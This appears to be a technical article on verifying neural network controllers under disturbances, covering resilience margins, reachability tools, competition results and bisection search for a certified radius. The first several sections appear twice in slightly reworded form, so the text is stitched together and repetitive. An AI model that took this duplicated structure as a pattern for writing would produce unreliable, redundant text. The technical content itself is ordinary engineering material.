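# Largest certifiable disturbance and parameter ranges for neural network controllers

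## The closed loop, its disturbances and the margin to be measured

A neural network controller is a neural network that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it, such as an acceleration for a car or a torque for a robot's joint. Engineers train these networks by reinforcement learning or by imitating an existing controller. Many do well in tests, but tests cover only the runs that somebody tried. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that no run within the stated assumptions ends in a violation such as a collision. Those assumptions usually include a bound on disturbances, such as wind, sensor error and anything else the designer cannot predict exactly. Somebody has to choose that bound, and a controller proved safe for a small bound may also be safe for one several times as large. For a given controller and model, the threshold beyond which safety fails is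 a definite number. It seldom has a formula, so in practice engineers bracket it between a disturbance size that a tool has proved safe and one at which a search has found a failure.

### The plant, the controller and the loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Verification treats the plant as a mathematical model, which consists of a state (a list of numbers such as positions and speeds) and a rule for how the state changes under a command. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which records a yearly friendly competition among verification tools, describes a cruise-control benchmark in which one car follows another that suddenly brakes. The controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. It receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and it outputs an acceleration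 command every 0.1 s. The command stays constant between updates because, as *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) notes, the network cannot in practice be evaluated continuously.

The command changes the car's speed, the speed changes the distance, and the distance is an input to the network a tenth of a second later. The plant and the controller, acting on each other over time, form the closed loop. If the plant follows x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) in discrete steps k and the controller sets u(k) = π(x(k)), the loop is the map x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))). Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call this map g in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. An error in one step passes through g in the next, so a proof about the network alone does not establish how the loop behaves.

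A safety claim must specify a set of initial states, a requirement and a horizon, the length of time for which the claim holds. In the cruise-control benchmark, the following car starts at a position between 10 and 11 and the lead car between 90 and 110. The distance between them must never fall below 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, over a horizon of 5 s, or 50 commands. Other requirements are that the state reaches a given set. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) combines the two kinds, requiring the state to be in a goal set at the end and outside given avoid sets at every earlier step.

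The reachable set consists of all states that the loop can enter from the initial states under the allowed disturbances. Without disturbances, the set at step 0 is the set of initial states, and the set at step k+1 is the image of the set at step k under g. If no reachable set touches an avoid set, the loop is safe over the horizon. Computing these sets exactly is intractable when the loop contains a neural network, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and is usually larger. If the over-approximations touch no avoid set, the loop is still proven safe. But an over-approximation may overlap an avoid set that no trajectory enters, and then, as Everett and colleagues observe, verification can fail on a loop that meets its requirement.

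### Where disturbances enter

An additive disturbance, such as a gust of wind pushing a car, adds a term to the plant's equation regardless of what the controller does, and the term may change from step to step. For example, the competition's unicycle benchmark, a simple car model, adds an error w of at most 0.0001 in absolute value to the commanded acceleration.

Observation noise enters at the network's input. If a radar overstates the distance to the car ahead by half a metre, the plant is undisturbed, but the network computes its command from the wrong distance. The resulting harm depends on how steeply the network's output changes near that input. Everett and colleagues model process noise and observation noise separately, adding process noise ω to the next state and observation noise ν to the controller's input, each confined to a known interval.

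Unlike both, an unknown plant parameter, such as the mass of a vehicle with an unknown load, keeps one value for the whole run. It also tends to multiply other quantities; a heavier car, for example, responds less to every command. The designer assumes a nominal value, and the disturbance size is the distance from that value within which the proof must hold. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) treats all these cases, as well as steering errors, as deviations of parameters from a nominal point. In its motivating example, a network drives a small simulated car between two boundaries. Every plotted trajectory stays inside when the factors on steering and speed are nominal, but the car can cross a boundary under the same network when those factors are altered.

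### The true margin

Let ε denote the disturbance size. The true margin ε* is the supremum of the values ε for which every trajectory with disturbances bounded by ε meets the requirement. Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, define this quantity under the name resilience. Their system is x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + d(k), where every component of d(k) has absolute value at most ε at every step, and their requirements come from a temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay in this set" or "reach that set at step 3". With ξ(x, ε) for the set of all trajectories from the initial state x under such disturbances, and ψ for the requirement, the resilience is

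g_ψ(x) = sup { ε ≥ 0 : every trajectory in ξ(x, ε) satisfies ψ },

provided that the undisturbed trajectory satisfies ψ, and 0 otherwise. For a set of initial states the resilience is the infimum over its members, so the worst starting point fixes the number. Nothing in the definition refers to neural networks, but a trained controller is a fixed function, and f can stand for plant and controller together. For observation noise or an uncertain parameter one replaces ξ(x, ε) by the trajectories which that kind of disturbance produces. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, carry the definition over to differential equations and compute a lower bound on the value.

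An invented example illustrates the margin. The plant has one state, x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) + d(k), and starts at 0. The controller is a network of two neurons that outputs zero while x lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and pushes back beyond that range with four times the excess. The state x must stay between −0.9 and 0.9 for two steps. It is d(0) after one step and 2d(0) + d(1) after two, as long as d(0) is too small to make the controller act. If each disturbance is at most ε in magnitude, the largest possible deviation is 3ε, so the true margin is 0.3.

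Resilience is easy to confuse with the robustness of a single trajectory, a much older notion in temporal logic. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) describes a signal's robustness degree as the amount of additive noise it can tolerate before the requirement changes from true to false.

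## The closed loop, its disturbances and the margin to be measured

A neural network controller is a neural network that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it, such as an acceleration for a car or a torque for a robot's joint. Engineers train these networks by reinforcement learning or by imitating an existing controller. Many do well in tests, but tests cover only the runs that somebody tried. Formal verification seeks a mathematical proof that no run within the stated assumptions ends in a violation such as a collision. Those assumptions usually include a bound on disturbances, which are wind, sensor error and anything else the designer cannot predict exactly. Somebody has to choose this bound, and a controller proved safe for a small bound may in fact be safe for one several times as large. For a given controller and model, there is a definite limit to how large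 the bound can grow before safety fails. There is seldom a formula for this limit, so in practice engineers bracket it between a size that a tool has proved safe and a size at which a search has found a failure.

### The plant, the controller and the loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Verification uses a mathematical model of the plant, which consists of a state (a list of numbers such as positions and speeds) and a rule for how the state changes under a command. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the record of a yearly friendly competition among verification tools, describes a cruise-control benchmark in which one car follows another that suddenly brakes. The controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. It receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative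 speed, and it outputs a new acceleration command every 0.1 s. The command stays constant between updates because, as *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) notes, nobody can evaluate the network continuously in practice.

The command changes the car's speed, the speed changes the distance, and the distance is an input to the network a tenth of a second later. The plant and the controller, acting on each other over time, form the closed loop. If the plant follows x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) in discrete steps k and the controller sets u(k) = π(x(k)), the loop is the map x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) abbreviates this map as g. An error in one step passes through g again in the next, so a proof about the network alone does not establish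 how the loop behaves.

A safety claim must specify a set of initial states, a requirement and a horizon, the length of time for which the claim holds. In the cruise-control benchmark, the following car starts at a position between 10 and 11 and the lead car between 90 and 110. The distance between them must never fall below 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, and the horizon is 5 s, or 50 commands. Other requirements specify where the state must arrive. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) combines avoidance with arrival by requiring the state to stay out of given avoid sets throughout and to be in a goal set at the end.

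The reachable set consists of all states that the loop can enter from the initial states under the allowed disturbances. The set at step 0 is the set of initial states and, without disturbances, the set at step k+1 is the image under g of the set at step k. If no reachable set touches an avoid set, the loop is safe over the horizon. Computing these sets exactly is intractable for such loops, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the reachable set and is usually larger. If the over-approximation does not overlap the avoid sets, neither does the reachable set. But an over-approximation may overlap an avoid set that no trajectory enters, so verification can fail on a loop that meets its requirement, as Everett and colleagues observe.

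### Where disturbances enter

An additive disturbance, such as a gust of wind pushing a car, adds a term to the plant's equation regardless of what the controller does. The term may change from step to step. In the competition's unicycle benchmark, a simple car model, this term is an error w, at most 0.0001 in absolute value, added to the commanded acceleration.

Observation noise enters at the network's input. Suppose a radar overstates the distance to the car ahead by half a metre. The network then computes its command from the wrong distance, and the error affects the plant only through that command. The harm depends on how steeply the network's output changes near that input. Everett and colleagues model the two effects separately, with process noise ω in the equation for the next state and measurement noise ν in the controller's input, each within a known interval.

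An unknown plant parameter, such as the mass of a vehicle with an unknown load, keeps one value for the whole run, whereas wind and sensor error fluctuate. It also tends to multiply other quantities, as when a heavier car responds less to every command. The designer assumes a nominal value, and the claim must hold for all values within a set distance of it, which is the disturbance size. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, express wind, mass, sensor errors and steering errors all as deviations of parameters from a nominal point. In their motivating example, a network drives a small simulated car between two boundaries. The plotted trajectories stay inside when the factors on steering and speed are nominal, but the same network lets the car cross a boundary when those factors are altered.

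### The true margin

Let ε denote the disturbance size. The true margin ε* is the supremum of the values ε for which every trajectory with disturbances bounded by ε meets the requirement. Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, define this quantity under the name resilience. Their system is x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + d(k), where every component of d(k) has absolute value at most ε at every step. Their requirements come from a temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay in this set" or "be in that set at step 3". With ξ(x, ε) for the set of all trajectories from the initial state x under such disturbances, and ψ for the requirement, the resilience is

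g_ψ(x) = sup { ε ≥ 0 : every trajectory in ξ(x, ε) satisfies ψ },

provided that the undisturbed trajectory satisfies ψ, and 0 otherwise. For a set of initial states the resilience is the infimum over its members, so the worst starting point fixes the number. Nothing in the definition refers to neural networks, but a trained controller is a fixed function, and f can stand for plant and controller together. For observation noise or an uncertain parameter one replaces ξ(x, ε) by the trajectories which that kind of disturbance produces. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, carry the definition over to differential equations and compute a lower bound on its value.

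In an invented example, a plant has one state, x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) + d(k), which starts at 0 and, without control, doubles any deviation at each step. The controller is a network of two neurons that outputs zero while x is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it outputs four times the excess, with the opposite sign. The requirement is that x stay between −0.9 and 0.9 for two steps. The state is d(0) after one step and, if d(0) is between −0.5 and 0.5, 2d(0) + d(1) after two. With disturbances of at most ε in magnitude, the state can reach 3ε, so the true margin is 0.3.

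Resilience differs from the robustness of a single trajectory. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) explains the robustness degree of a signal as the amount of additive noise the signal can tolerate before the requirement changes its truth value. In the example, the undisturbed trajectory sits at 0, a distance of 0.9 from violation, so its robustness is 0.9. This is three times the true margin, because the plant doubles the first push before the second arrives. Saoud and colleagues object to robustness for this reason, saying that it widens the finished trajectory by a uniform amount and leaves out the dynamics, while an actual disturbance affects how the state evolves. The two measures can also have different units. For the cruise-control car, the usual robustness score of one run is the smallest surplus of actual over required distance, which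 is a length, while its resilience to gusts would be an acceleration.

The definition uses a supremum rather than a maximum because the loop may or may not be safe at exactly ε*. In the example it is safe there, because the state is allowed to reach 0.9. If the state had to stay strictly below 0.9, every size under 0.3 would be safe, but 0.3 itself would not. Saoud and colleagues prove that the supremum is a maximum if f is continuous and the requirement is closed, meaning that a limit of satisfying trajectories also satisfies it. Networks with the usual activation functions are continuous, but some controllers built from them are not. In the competition's aircraft benchmark, the controller issues whichever of nine advisories has the best score, so its command can jump when two scores cross.

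### Nested sets and the trap of exact sizes

If the loop is safe at ε, it is safe at every smaller size. Saoud and colleagues prove this by noting that every disturbance sequence within a smaller bound ε′ is also within ε. The set of trajectories ξ(x, ε′) is therefore a subset of ξ(x, ε), and anything true of all trajectories in the larger set is true of all those in the smaller. The proof needs only nested disturbance sets, so it applies to any plant, network or requirement. It follows that the safe sizes form an interval starting at 0, unless the loop fails even without disturbances.

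The argument fails if one tests only disturbances of exactly size ε, because a smaller disturbance can cause a violation that a larger one does not. Suppose the invented plant receives a single push at the first step and none at the second. A push of 0.5 does not trigger the controller, and the state doubles to 1.0, a violation. A push of 0.6 triggers a control input of −0.4, and the state ends at 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is allowed. By symmetry, a push of −0.6 is also safe. An engineer who tested only these two pushes of size 0.6 might report safety "at 0.6", although the true margin for single pushes is 0.45. In a linear loop with a convex safe set, testing only full-size disturbances would be enough, because there is always a worst-case disturbance of full size. That guarantee is lost when a network reacts differently to weak and strong pushes.

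Parameters behave in the same way. Zhang and colleagues point out that the set of parameter values a controller tolerates can be non-convex or even fall into separate pieces. For example, a car may be safe at a mass far from the nominal one but unsafe at a mass in between. Still, if the car is safe at every mass within a given distance of the nominal value, it is also safe at every mass within any smaller distance.

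### Three verdicts and the inequality between them

A verification run at one disturbance size can end in three ways, which Li and colleagues list for their tool as "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". Verified means the tool has proved the requirement for every trajectory within the bound. Falsified means it has found a specific trajectory that violates the requirement. A simulated violation needs checking because numerical simulation has rounding and integration errors. The tool CORA, for example, repeats the simulation with set computations that enclose the exact trajectory before it reports a violation.

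A result of "unknown" means that the verification attempt was inconclusive, so it should not be counted as a failure of the closed loop. In the 2026 competition, CORA returned "unknown" for one controller of a double pendulum after about 6 s. Two other tools proved that this controller satisfies the same requirement after splitting the initial set into smaller pieces. CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces and took 67 s, while JuliaReach used 72 and took nearly 14 minutes.

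The certified radius is the largest size with a proof. Call it c. All trajectories within c are safe, so c belongs to the set of safe sizes and cannot exceed its supremum: c ≤ ε*. The falsifying radius, call it r, is the smallest size at which a search has found a violation, that is, the peak of the mildest violating disturbance found so far. Suppose that ε* were greater than r. By the definition of a supremum some safe size would lie above r, and by monotonicity r would be safe too, which contradicts the violation. Hence

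certified radius ≤ true margin ≤ falsifying radius.

Only the right half depends on nestedness. Unknown verdicts change neither number. For the invented plant, a tool might prove safety at 0.25, and a search might find that a steady push of 0.32 drives the state to 0.96. The true margin of 0.3 lies between them. The gap is the distance from 0.25 to 0.32, and it may come from a cautious proof, a weak search or both.

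All this assumes that both sides address the same problem, with the same model, initial states, horizon and disturbance class. Published results can differ in these respects. Sasaki and colleagues report that three tools verified a single-pendulum benchmark while a fourth, immrax, falsified it. Both verdicts may be correct, because immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously, while the others hold each command for 0.05 s, so the closed loops differ. On a cart-pole benchmark, CORA's proof covers only an initial set shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension. JuliaReach treats the error w in the unicycle as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes sign during the run.

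The horizon matters just as much. Over one step the invented plant has a true margin of 0.9, over two steps 0.3.

The proof and the search need not treat exactly the same problem. The proof only has to cover every trajectory that the search may try, since a violation by a constant w also counts against a claim about all varying w. If the search tries trajectories that the proof does not cover, it can find a violation below the certified bound. For the invented plant, a proof for single pushes may correctly reach 0.4, while a search over lasting pushes may correctly find a violation at 0.32. Correct results cannot conflict in this way when both sides treat the same problem, so anyone who finds such a conflict should compare the two set-ups and then look for a bug.

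## How a reachability tool reaches a verdict at one disturbance size

Every certified radius comes from proofs at individual disturbance sizes. To attempt one, the user fixes ε together with the initial states, the requirement and the horizon, and the tool computes an over-approximation of the reachable set one control period at a time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, set out the loop that most tools share, for plants without disturbances. With disturbances added, and with X_k for the computed set at the start of period k, one pass goes as follows:

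1. Enclose every command that the network can output for a state in X_k, after widening the network's input by any sensor noise.
2. Enclose every state that the plant can pass through during the period under those commands and any disturbance of size at most ε.
3. Check that this enclosure does not touch the unsafe set.
4. Take the enclosure at the end of the period, simplify its description, and use the result as X_{k+1}.

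If the check succeeds in every period up to the horizon, the verdict is "verified". If it fails in any period, the verdict is "unknown" unless the tool also finds a real violation.

If the system must reach a goal set, the enclosure must lie wholly inside that set, which can require great precision. In the competition's unicycle benchmark, simulated cars enter the goal only at the final time, 10 s. JuliaReach therefore checked the enclosure at exactly that instant, because it is smaller than the enclosure for the whole last time step.

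### Bounding the network

A common activation function, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron's input ranges from a to b as the state ranges over X_k. If zero is not between a and b, the ReLU is a straight line on the interval and the tool loses no precision. Otherwise the simplest enclosure is a strip whose upper edge is the line joining the function's values at a and b. The lower edge is the same line, moved down just far enough to lie on or below the function. A lemma of Wang and colleagues implies that this shift is the height of the upper edge at zero, which is −ab/(b − a). For an interval from −r to r, the shift is r/2.

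A larger ε therefore reduces precision both by widening the strips in proportion to r and by bringing zero into the intervals of neurons that were exact before. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid have no kink, so on a narrow interval a tangent line has an error of order r², and halving the interval cuts that error to about a quarter.

Sensor noise directly affects this step. Everett and colleagues add half the width of the noise interval to the radius over which they bound the network. Noisier measurements make the actual commands vary more and also loosen the bounds.

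Tighter bounds on single neurons do not always give tighter bounds on the network. Wang and colleagues compare two cubic approximations of the sigmoid, whose error intervals are 0.00027 and 0.00048 wide. When they feed the same uncertain input into both, the more accurate cubic gives an error interval 0.094 wide, while the other gives one 0.051 wide. Their tool, POLAR-Express, therefore computes two kinds of approximation and keeps whichever gives the narrower error interval after the input is fed in.

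### The link between state and command

A tool can lose far more if it doesn't track which command belongs to which state. In an invented loop, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + d(k), the controller outputs exactly u = −x and the disturbance d(k) lies between −ε and ε. The state and the command cancel, so the next state is d(k), and a loop that starts at 0 stays within ε of 0. If a tool passes only ranges from the network to the plant, then when x lies between −r and r, so does u, and the tool must allow for both being r at once. Its bound on the next state is therefore 2r + ε. Starting from 0, the bound after k periods is (2^k − 1)ε, or 1,023ε after ten. If x must stay between −1 and 1 for ten periods, the true margin is 1, but this tool can certify no more than about 0.001.

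Everett and colleagues avoid most of this loss for linear plants. They bound the network's output π(y) above and below by linear functions of the measurement y, so that Φy + β ≤ π(y) ≤ Ψy + α. For each face of the next state set, they pick the bound that pushes the state furthest in that direction, then maximise over all states in X_k. The range of commands they consider therefore depends on the state. Earlier methods applied both extreme commands at every state, which Everett and colleagues point out no controller would do outside pathological examples.

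Published results suggest how much the link between the network and plant analyses matters. Wang and colleagues built a baseline that passes only ranges between the network verifier α,β-CROWN and Flow*, a tool for plants. It decided 2 of 29 problems and returned "unknown" on the rest, although both components work well separately. CROWN-Reach uses closely related components but combines the network's linear bounds symbolically with the description of the plant's motion. It decided 21 of the 22 problem instances for which Sasaki and colleagues list verdicts. On the attitude control of a rigid body, the baseline returned "unknown" after 583 s, while CROWN-Reach produced a proof in 3.2 s. The machines and many of the problems differ, and CROWN-Reach also splits some initial sets, so not all of the improvement is due to the link.

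### Moving the plant forward

For a linear plant in discrete time, this step can be exact. The tool maps the set and adds the disturbance set, which widens the mapped set in each direction by exactly as much as the disturbance can contribute.

Reachability tools have to approximate nonlinear plants. For example, a unicycle's speed along one axis is v cos θ, where v is its speed and θ its heading. If a tool replaces the cosine with its tangent line at a central heading, the error for headings within r of that value can reach r²/2, which is 0.005 for r = 0.1 and 0.02 for r = 0.2. The value of r depends on the width of the current state set, which includes the effect of earlier disturbances.

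In continuous time, the tool must also enclose the motion between two commands, since a violation may occur there. Many tools use a Taylor model, which consists of a polynomial and an interval, called the remainder, that covers the polynomial's error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes how to obtain a valid remainder. The tool starts with a candidate interval, substitutes it and the polynomial into the integral form of the plant's equation, and computes a new interval. If the new interval lies inside the candidate, the enclosure is valid and the tool can shrink it further. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the candidate and repeats the check. If the set of states or disturbances is large, there may be no valid interval at the chosen time step, and a shorter step requires more computation.

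Disturbances are hard to represent in this scheme. Wang and colleagues note that without them, the state is a function of only the initial state and time. The polynomial approximates this function, but a gust that changes from period to period depends on neither input. The tool can give each new disturbance its own variable, which makes the polynomial grow with the horizon, or it can put the disturbance into the remainder, which loses the link between its later effects on the state and on the command.

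### Simplifying the set

The description of the reachable set would grow in every period, so tools replace the set from time to time with a simpler one that contains it. Suppose the loop rotates the state by 45° per period and the tool keeps only boxes with sides along the axes. If the set starts as a square box, each period's box is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight periods the true set is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide, and this growth is called the wrapping effect.

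Wang and colleagues reduce it inside the network by storing intervals together with the matrices that act on them. The tool multiplies the matrices first and computes one box at the end. But the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers rather than linearly.

Wrapping enlarges small and large sets by the same factor, so by itself it scales the certified radius down. Losses from curvature grow faster than the set does, and this produces a sudden breakdown. Suppose that a tool's bound r_k on the state follows

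r_{k+1} = 0.5 r_k + r_k² + ε, with r_0 = 0.

The first term is the controller's damping, and the squared term represents approximation errors that the true loop does not have. Without the squared term, the state would never exceed 2ε. At ε = 0.06, the bound rises towards 0.2 but never reaches it. At ε = 0.07, it reaches 0.31 after 20 periods, passes 1 at the 32nd and passes 18 at the 35th. If the state is required to stay within 0.3, the tool verifies ε = 0.06 over any horizon. It verifies ε = 0.07 over 19 periods but returns "unknown" over 20, even though the true state stays within 0.14.

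Real tools fail in much the same way. In the competition's spacecraft-docking benchmark, simulated trajectories look stable, but the sets CORA computes explode over the 40 s horizon. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent control steps have a similar effect on the cart-pole benchmark, where the network acts every 0.02 s for 10 s, so errors pass through the loop 500 times.

### Ways to represent a set

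The representation a tool uses determines which of these losses occur. Boxes, which store one interval per variable, need the least computation. They record no relation between variables and have the largest wrapping error.

A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of line segments, and contains every point reachable from the centre by moving some way along each segment. Linear maps and added disturbances turn zonotopes into zonotopes without error, but the number of segments grows every period. All zonotopes are convex and symmetric, and a nonlinear loop can bend a set out of that shape. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the movements, so they can describe curved sets.

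NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets. A star set also has a centre and directions, but linear inequalities limit how far one can move along them. Splitting the set exactly where a neuron's input is zero and treating the two parts separately removes the ReLU error. The number of parts can double with each neuron, so exact analysis of a network with many neurons soon takes a lot of computation.

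Taylor models keep the most information, because the polynomial expresses the current state in terms of the initial one. They also take a lot of computation, since a general cubic in 12 variables has 455 terms. According to Shen and Chou, linear Taylor models propagated through a network are often too loose, and higher-order ones take too much computation. They use Taylor models for the plant and CROWN for the network. CROWN computes linear bounds by working backwards from the output, so each layer's bounds take account of the layers after it. POLAR-Express uses polynomials for the network as well. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network.

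### Splitting the state set

If the enclosure is too loose, the user can split the initial set into pieces and verify each one separately. The loop is safe if every piece passes. Splitting tightens the enclosure because fewer neurons have zero in their input range in a narrower piece, and halving a piece's width divides a quadratic remainder by four. But cutting each of n dimensions in two gives 2^n pieces. Everett and colleagues report that, with splitting, their linear method reduced conservatism fivefold with 150 times less computation than an in principle tighter method that does not split.

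Splitting the initial set helps less against disturbances, because every piece is still subject to the full disturbance in every period. The accumulated effect may eventually account for most of the reachable set's width. Splitting the disturbance range in two in every period would produce 2^K cases over K periods. An uncertain parameter is easier to handle because its value stays constant, so one split of its range holds for the whole run.

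The yearly competition shows how differently tools depend on splitting. The next table gives 2026 results for three tools. NNV did not take part that year, so its column comes from *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which used the same benchmarks and type of server. "Pieces" is the number of parts the initial set was split into, where the reports give it.

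| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s | proved, 27 s |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4.1 s, 12 pieces | proved, 99 s, 1,400 pieces |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU network | proved, 9.0 s | proved, 2.9 s, 12 pieces | proved, 66 s, 240 pieces | proved, 25 s |
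| Unicycle with disturbance | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | proved, 7.1 s, 21 pieces | unknown |
| Quadrotor, 12 states | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | unknown | unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard network | proved, 412 s, split recursively | proved, 135 s, 640 pieces | not proved | not proved |

No tool is fastest on every benchmark. CORA is about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor but takes three times as long on the navigation task. Run time also depends on the controller. CORA's time on the navigation task falls from 412 s to 2.3 s with a second network that was trained on sets of states.

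Wang and colleagues compare seven tools, including their own, POLAR-Express. It reached a verdict on all 29 problems mentioned above and on one more, a quadrotor with a switching controller. Verisig 2.0, the tool most similar in method, produced almost identical sets on small problems but took much longer. On a cruise-control problem it took 1,980 s, compared with 2.8 s for POLAR-Express, 3.7 s for CORA and 10 s for RINO, a tool based on interval Taylor series. RINO was fast on small systems, but it handled only differentiable activations and crashed several times on divisions by zero. Because Wang and colleagues developed POLAR-Express, their skill with the other tools may have affected the results, although they say they tuned every tool for each problem.

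### What the tools assume about disturbances

These rankings don't show which tool certifies the largest disturbance, because the tools in the competition give verdicts on fixed problems. Only the unicycle benchmark has a disturbance bounded by an interval, and that interval is very small. Three tools proved that instance. JuliaReach's proof covers only a constant disturbance, and Sasaki and colleagues do not describe how the other two tools treated it. No benchmark has an uncertain plant parameter, though a tool for nonlinear plants can treat a parameter as an extra state that never changes.

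In the aircraft benchmark, the pilot's choice of acceleration acts as a disturbance. After most advisories the pilot may choose among several accelerations, and the original requirement covers every choice. The 2026 entrants fixed the choice in advance, either to the middle value or to the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, both CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety with the middle value and found a violation with the other. Even a proof with the second rule covers only one sequence of choices, which may not be the worst over ten seconds because the rule picks what looks worst at each second.

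Some papers state their disturbance model, as Everett and colleagues do for process and measurement noise. In Shen and Chou's formulation, ε is the uncertainty of the initial state, so a certified ε cannot be compared with a bound on recurring gusts. The loop of Wang and colleagues has no disturbance term, but its plant step accepts a set of commands, each constant for one period. If a disturbance adds to the command and is also constant within each period, widening that set by ε covers it. A disturbance that varies within a period needs a plant method that allows for that variation.

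### Proofs for all time

An invariant set lets the tool prove safety for all time, whereas everything so far covers only a finite horizon. A set S is invariant if, from every state in S and under every disturbance of size at most ε, the next state is also in S. If S contains the initial states, and no trajectory that starts in S touches the unsafe set during one period, the loop is safe forever. The tool needs to examine only one period, so errors do not accumulate over many periods.

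In the recurrence above, with ε = 0.06, a state within 0.2 of zero has a successor within 0.1 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.2 of zero, so the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is invariant. At ε = 0.07, this kind of bound yields no invariant interval. Ordinary propagation can also produce a proof that holds for all time. If the set reached after some number of periods lies entirely inside the initial set, the same argument applies again from there, as long as neither the loop nor the disturbance bound changes with time.

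Finding S is difficult. Wang and colleagues say that computing invariants is still hard for systems with many variables and general nonlinear dynamics, which is why most tools propagate sets over a finite horizon. Some tasks also call for a finite horizon. In the cruise-control benchmark, the lead car starts at a speed of about 32 and brakes at about 2 throughout, so in the model it would be driving backwards after about 16 s. A claim for all time would be of little use there.

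A disturbance size certified with an invariant set is certified for every time horizon. It may be much smaller than the largest size a tool can certify for 5 s, but the difference isn't necessarily due to conservatism, because the true margin can shrink as the horizon grows.

### Unknown verdicts and tool settings

Two other tools proved the quadrotor requirement, so JuliaReach's "unknown" came from enclosures that were too large. JuliaReach proved the requirement only after its developers shrank the initial intervals to 1% of their original width. For docking, they had to halve the range of initial velocities.

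The largest ε that a tool can verify also depends on the tool's settings. Changing the time step, polynomial order or number of pieces may raise or lower it. The competition's entrants chose such settings by hand for each benchmark. For example, JuliaReach used an error tolerance of 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums and 0.1 for the unicycle.

Time limits have the same effect. JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum took 40 minutes in 2025 and 14 minutes after its developers rewrote the underlying libraries. With a 30-minute limit, the verdict would have changed from "unknown" to "verified" for the same method and controller. Run times are also measured in different ways. Wang and colleagues found that JuliaReach by default reports the time of a second, faster run, and they counted the first.

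A certified radius should therefore be reported with the tool's version, settings, time limit and hardware. In the same comparison, simulated trajectories of a quadrotor left the sets that CORA had computed, which is impossible if those sets are over-approximations. Checking simulated runs against the computed sets is a quick test for such errors, although passing it does not show that the tool is sound.

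## Searching for the largest certified disturbance by bisection

Running the tool at one disturbance size does not show the largest size it can certify. To find a certified radius, the user runs the tool at several sizes, usually chosen by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval between a size the tool certified and one it did not.

### The algorithm

The user fixes the model, the initial states, the requirement, the horizon and the tool's settings, so that only ε varies. The user also chooses a tolerance τ, the precision that the answer should have. The search then runs as follows:

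1. Run the tool at ε = 0. If it finds no proof, stop and report that there is no certified radius.
2. Run the tool at a small starting size. After each proof, make that size the lower end and double it. The first size without a proof becomes the upper end. If the starting size already has no proof, the lower end is 0.
3. While the two ends are more than τ apart, run the tool at the midpoint. After a proof, move the lower end there. After any other verdict, move the upper end there.
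4. Report the lower end.

If verification fails at ε = 0, the search ends. JuliaReach, for example, could not verify the competition's quadrotor even without disturbances. The doubling of ε also needs a cap, such as the strongest wind that could ever occur, because some control loops are safe under disturbances of any size and the doubling could otherwise continue forever.

The upper end is a falsifying radius only if the tool returned an actual violation there.

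Each run in step 3 halves the bracket. If the initial width is w, the width after n runs is w/2ⁿ, so reaching the tolerance τ takes log₂(w/τ) runs, rounded up. For a bracket of [0, 1] and a tolerance of 0.001, log₂ 1000 is 9.97, so the search takes 10 runs. A grid with the same spacing would take 1,000 runs. Making the tolerance ten times smaller adds only three or four runs to the search.

Steps 1 and 2 also require runs. Suppose a tool can prove every disturbance size up to 0.25 and the search starts at 0.01. Doubling reaches 0.32 on the sixth run and leaves the bracket [0.16, 0.32], which takes eight more runs to narrow to a width of 0.001. The run at zero brings the total to 15. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same midpoint rule and adds an iteration limit as a second way to stop.

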